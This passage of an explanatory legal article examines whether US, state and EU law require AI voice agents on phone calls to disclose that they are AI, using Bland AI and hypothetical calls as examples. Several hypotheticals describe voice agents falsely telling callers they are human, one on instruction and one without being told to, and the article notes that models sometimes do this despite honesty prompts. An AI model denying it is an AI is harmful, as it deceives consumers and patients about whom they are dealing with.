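Bland AI has grown quickly since then. It had raised a total of $22 million by August 2024, and it now advertises a Series C, a later-stage funding round, on its website "with over $100M raised". The company says it has resolved about 1.27 billion calls.

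Bland AI has also moved beyond the customers Burke described. It now sells an Agent Phone Plan, which gives a person's own AI assistant a phone number. The assistant can start the sign-up, and its owner approves it through a link. Plushcap's *Bland Blog*, an index of the company's posts, lists more than thirty from October and early November 2026 about giving assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Grok Bot a way to call or text. One explains how an assistant can phone a business with a question. On that call, the employee who picked up would be the person wondering whether the voice is human, and the deployer would be a private individual who may never have thought about disclosure.

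## Does the law require a calling bot to say it is an AI?

No US federal rule specifically requires a calling bot to say that it is an AI. A business that uses an AI voice to call someone usually needs that person's consent beforehand, and the bot has to name the business at the start of the call. A bot can meet both requirements and still claim to be human. Whether that claim is illegal depends on general laws against deceiving consumers and on the state where the person called lives. In the European Union, the AI Act requires suppliers of voice agents to make sure people know from the start that they are talking to an AI.

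Bland's sample greeting, "Hello, this is Claire calling from Dr. Smith's office," shows how easy it is to confuse these duties. Consent determines whether the clinic may call the patient, and the greeting identifies the clinic, but the patient would need a separate disclosure to learn that Claire is software.

### The 2024 ruling on AI voices

The TCPA restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" but doesn't define the phrase. In a ruling released on February 8, 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone service, said the phrase covers AI-generated voices, including those of bots that can hold a conversation. Before then, a company could have argued that such a bot was more like a live agent than a recording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) links the ruling's timing to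 calls that thousands of New Hampshire voters received in late January in an imitation of President Biden's voice.

The FCC's ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), treats AI voices as artificial because no person is speaking. The FCC had earlier decided that the TCPA covers calls made with soundboards, which live agents use to play recorded clips, even though a human chooses the clips. It applied the same reasoning to AI and left no exception for "technologies that purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent".

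A business therefore needs consent before its voice agent calls someone, except in an emergency or when an exemption applies. If the call advertises or sells something, the consent must be in writing and the agent must offer a way to stop further calls. People who receive a call without consenting can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

The ruling doesn't require the agent to say it is an AI. The FCC thought the need for consent would partly make up for this, since people who had agreed to AI calls would know to be cautious. That seems optimistic when someone consented months earlier by ticking a box on a web form that mentioned "artificial or prerecorded" voices. The ruling also covers only calls that a business makes, not calls it receives. And it doesn't apply to a human agent who uses AI for help during a call, as Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned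 Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA as Artificial* (2024) points out.

Private lawsuits are now slightly less predictable. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA. A company could therefore ask a judge to decide whether its bot has an "artificial" voice. It would probably lose, because a bot's voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

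### The proposed disclosure rule

In August 2024, less than six weeks after the Wired article, the FCC proposed a disclosure requirement. Under the text published in the Federal Register that September, callers using an AI-generated voice would have to say so clearly at the beginning of each call and mention AI-generated calls when asking for consent. The proposal confirms that the current rules don't require callers to reveal what technology they are using.

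The FCC's proposal would cover outbound calls only. The TCPA applies to calls that a business makes or initiates, and the FCC said it wanted to avoid burdening the customer service systems that many companies already use to answer the phone. The proposal also focuses on the opening of the call and has no separate rule for what the bot says about itself later.

The rule still wasn't final in May 2026, according to *US Voice AI Regulations 2026* (2026), a guide from the software developer Softcery. Softcery expected the FCC to adopt it within a year. The FCC appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the rule since, so it binds nobody as of December 2026. Softcery's forecast looks doubtful. *The 2026 TCPA Compliance Playbook for Voice AI Outbound* (2026), from Retell AI, which sells voice agents, describes the FCC under its current chairman, Brendan Carr, as favoring lighter regulation.

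The FCC's other recent work on robocalls supports that description. In October 2025 its three commissioners voted unanimously to propose trimming several TCPA rules, including one on giving a phone number in prerecorded messages, as Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* reports. A year later the FCC invited comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organizations use AI voices to call cellphones without consent. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) quotes Commissioner Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, predicting "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation." An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order on the request, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

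### Ordinary deception law

A business can break the law by hiding a bot even where no AI rule applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceiving consumers. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) explains that this ban can require a company to disclose a chatbot if consumers wouldn't expect one and its presence is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. State consumer protection laws work similarly.

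This standard is harsher on a bot that lies than on one that doesn't mention it is an AI. Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC presumes that express claims, such as "Yes, I'm a real person", are material. If the bot only keeps quiet, the FTC would have to show that the omission mattered to customers. The company's motive could help show this, because a company that hides its bot to avoid losing sales presumably believes that its customers care.

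The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive, so the standard can also cover a bot that denies being an AI without being told to. But the standard applies only in commerce, and whether a denial is material has to be argued case by case.

### Four state laws

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is the best known of the state laws and probably the least useful against a phone bot. A business violates it by using a bot with intent to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive the person about the content of the communication and encourage a purchase or influence a vote. DLA Piper notes that this intent may often be hard to prove. A company could admit that it wanted its bot to pass as human and still argue that everything the bot said about the product was true.

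The statute also covers only bots that communicate "online", and it defines a bot as an automated online account, so an ordinary phone call doesn't fit the wording well. A business that clearly discloses the bot isn't liable, but the law doesn't set a time for the disclosure. It has no penalty of its own, so the state would have to sue under its unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

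Maine's law, passed in 2025, is much broader. It requires a business to tell consumers clearly and conspicuously that they aren't dealing with a human whenever its use of a chatbot or other computer technology in trade may mislead a reasonable person into thinking they are. The law's definition of chatbots includes ones that communicate by sound, but the law doesn't specify exactly when the notice must come. According to DLA Piper, a violation doesn't require proof that a consumer was misled or harmed. A violation is an unfair trade practice, and an intentional violator may have to pay up to $10,000.

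New Jersey's law is stricter about timing but covers fewer conversations. Anyone who uses a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate must disclose it at the start of the interaction. The law does not seem to cover a clinic that uses a bot to confirm an appointment.

Utah's rule comes closest to the situation in Wired's tests. A seller that uses generative AI with a consumer must disclose it if the consumer asks, unless the seller has already done so clearly. State-licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked at the start of high-risk interactions, such as giving medical advice. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

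Since a 2025 amendment to Utah's rule, a consumer has to ask clearly and unambiguously whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. That makes the duty easier to follow, but it leaves out people who don't ask directly, as most people in *RealityTest* didn't. Someone who tested a suspicious caller with a personal question would have no right under the rule to an honest answer.

### Can Washington override the states?

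In its January 2026 survey, DLA Piper expected more states to pass laws with their own variations. The federal government has been trying to reduce that variety. An executive order of December 11, 2025 instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with onerous ones. Mondaq's *ICYMI Issue 5 December 2025* (2025) adds that the order directed the FCC to adopt federal AI disclosure standards that would override state law.

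The order itself only tells the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. That sounds more like paperwork for model developers than an announcement on a phone call. An executive order also can't repeal a state statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt to override state law since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

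Congress could override state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). But it targets state laws "related to AI development" (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Maine's and Utah's rules govern how a shop or clinic uses a bot, not how a company develops one, so they might survive, depending on how broadly the courts read "related to". Even if they didn't, DLA Piper expects the general ban on deception to remain.

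### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design any system meant to interact directly with people so that they are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Disclosing this only when someone asks would be too late. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this duty from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

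An exception applies where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the context. A robotic voice reading out menu options might qualify, but a voice agent with a human name, filler words and background office noise would be unlikely to. If the person on the line has to ask whether they are talking to an AI, it probably isn't obvious. A separate exception covers some systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crime.

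The Act can apply to an American company that offers its system in the EU. US law mostly lets such a company leave disclosure to its customers, but the Act would make that difficult. A platform that made disclosure optional in Europe, as Bland's settings do, would need another way to make sure people were told they were talking to an AI.

### Three invented calls

Suppose a home security company has written consent to phone a woman in Maine and instructs its AI voice agent to say it is human. The agent names the company and offers an opt-out. She asks if she is talking to a real person, the agent says yes, and she buys an alarm. The company has complied with the TCPA but very likely broken Maine's law, and the FTC would have a strong deception case against it. If she lived in California, the company could argue that the state's bot law doesn't cover phone calls, but the general ban on deception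 would still apply.

The platform that carried out the instruction is harder to hold liable. The FTC can pursue a company for giving others the means to deceive, and in 2024 it did so against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, which suggests it is now reluctant to bring such cases. Platforms face a clearer risk when their clients' calls go to people who haven't consented to them. In 2014 the FCC proposed fining Dialing Services $2.9 million for prerecorded political calls that clients sent through its system. The FCC took the view that the company had made the calls itself.

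Suppose a clinic in Utah uses a prompt like Claire's to phone a patient and move an appointment. The patient asks whether Claire is a real person, and the agent answers "Yes, of course," although nobody told it to. The clinic has probably violated Utah's law, assuming a call about a paid appointment counts as part of a consumer transaction. Good intentions wouldn't excuse the clinic, and Utah also bars a business from defending itself against a consumer protection claim by arguing that generative AI made the false statement. The duty falls on the clinic, which could recover from the platform only if their contract allowed it.

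California would treat the clinic's call differently. Its bot law requires intent, so a bot that denied being an AI without being instructed to wouldn't violate it. But since 2025, a separate California law has required clinics that use generative AI to talk to patients about their health to say so at the start and end of an audio conversation, unless a licensed professional reviews the message first. The law exempts scheduling, but probably not a request for photographs of a patient's moles, as in Wired's role-play.

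Suppose a borrower phones an online lender about a late fee and a voice agent answers. Because the borrower made the call, neither the TCPA's consent rule nor the FCC's proposed rule would apply. The same goes for calls to the number on Bland's billboard. In Maine, the lender would have to disclose that the agent is an AI if it could pass for a person, and in Utah the lender would have to do so if the borrower asked. New Jersey's law probably wouldn't cover a question about a fee. In the EU, the company that supplied the agent would be responsible for making sure the borrower knew it was an AI.

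### Enforcement so far

Regulators have punished deceptive robocalls, but the prominent cases involved violations other than failing to disclose AI. In 2023 the FCC fined two political operatives and their firm more than $5.1 million for violating the TCPA with prerecorded calls meant to discourage people from voting. In 2024 it fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. DLA Piper's survey of the disclosure laws cites no enforcement action under any of them.

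Retell AI warns that state attorneys general and class-action lawyers aren't waiting for the FCC's disclosure rule. They may not need the rule, because a lawyer who can show that 10,000 people received AI calls without consenting can claim at least $5 million under the TCPA without proving that anyone was deceived. Concealment is also hard to police, because someone who never suspects that the caller is a bot has no reason to complain.

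### Should every bot have to disclose?

In November 2024 four consumer and privacy groups, including EPIC, told the FCC that its proposed rule was too broad. Their *Reply Comments* (Saunders and Carter, 2024) argued that a simple reminder of a medical appointment needs no AI disclosure, because a human has chosen the words, the patient can't talk back, and it makes no difference whether the voice is recorded or synthetic.

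They wanted disclosure at the start of any call in which a bot imitates a particular person's voice or holds a conversation. Their example was a debt collector's bot, which asks questions to find out what someone can pay and then presses for the money. Such a bot can state false information convincingly, and a person who thinks it is human may not know to double-check. By this test, Claire would have to say it is an AI, even though it is calling about an appointment, because patients can ask it questions and act on the answers.

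The FCC's own questions include much of the case against a general duty to disclose AI. It asked whether an announcement would add anything for people who already know which business is calling, and what it would cost small companies. It also proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice to make their own calls. Without that exemption, they would have to say that their voice is AI-generated.

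Another problem is that fraudsters will ignore any disclosure rule. If every honest business announced its bots, people might start assuming that a caller who made no announcement was human, which would help the fraudsters. I don't think this outweighs the benefit of disclosure on ordinary business calls, where most people never ask if the caller is a bot, but it is a reason not to present disclosure as protection against scams.

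These objections are about how many calls should open with an announcement, and none of them justifies letting a bot answer a sincere question falsely. The harder problem with banning false answers is that language models sometimes give them uninstructed, even when the prompt asks for honesty, so a strict ban would punish some businesses for answers they had tried to prevent. Utah has accepted that risk, but a seller there can avoid it by clearly disclosing the AI before anyone asks, which fulfills its duty.
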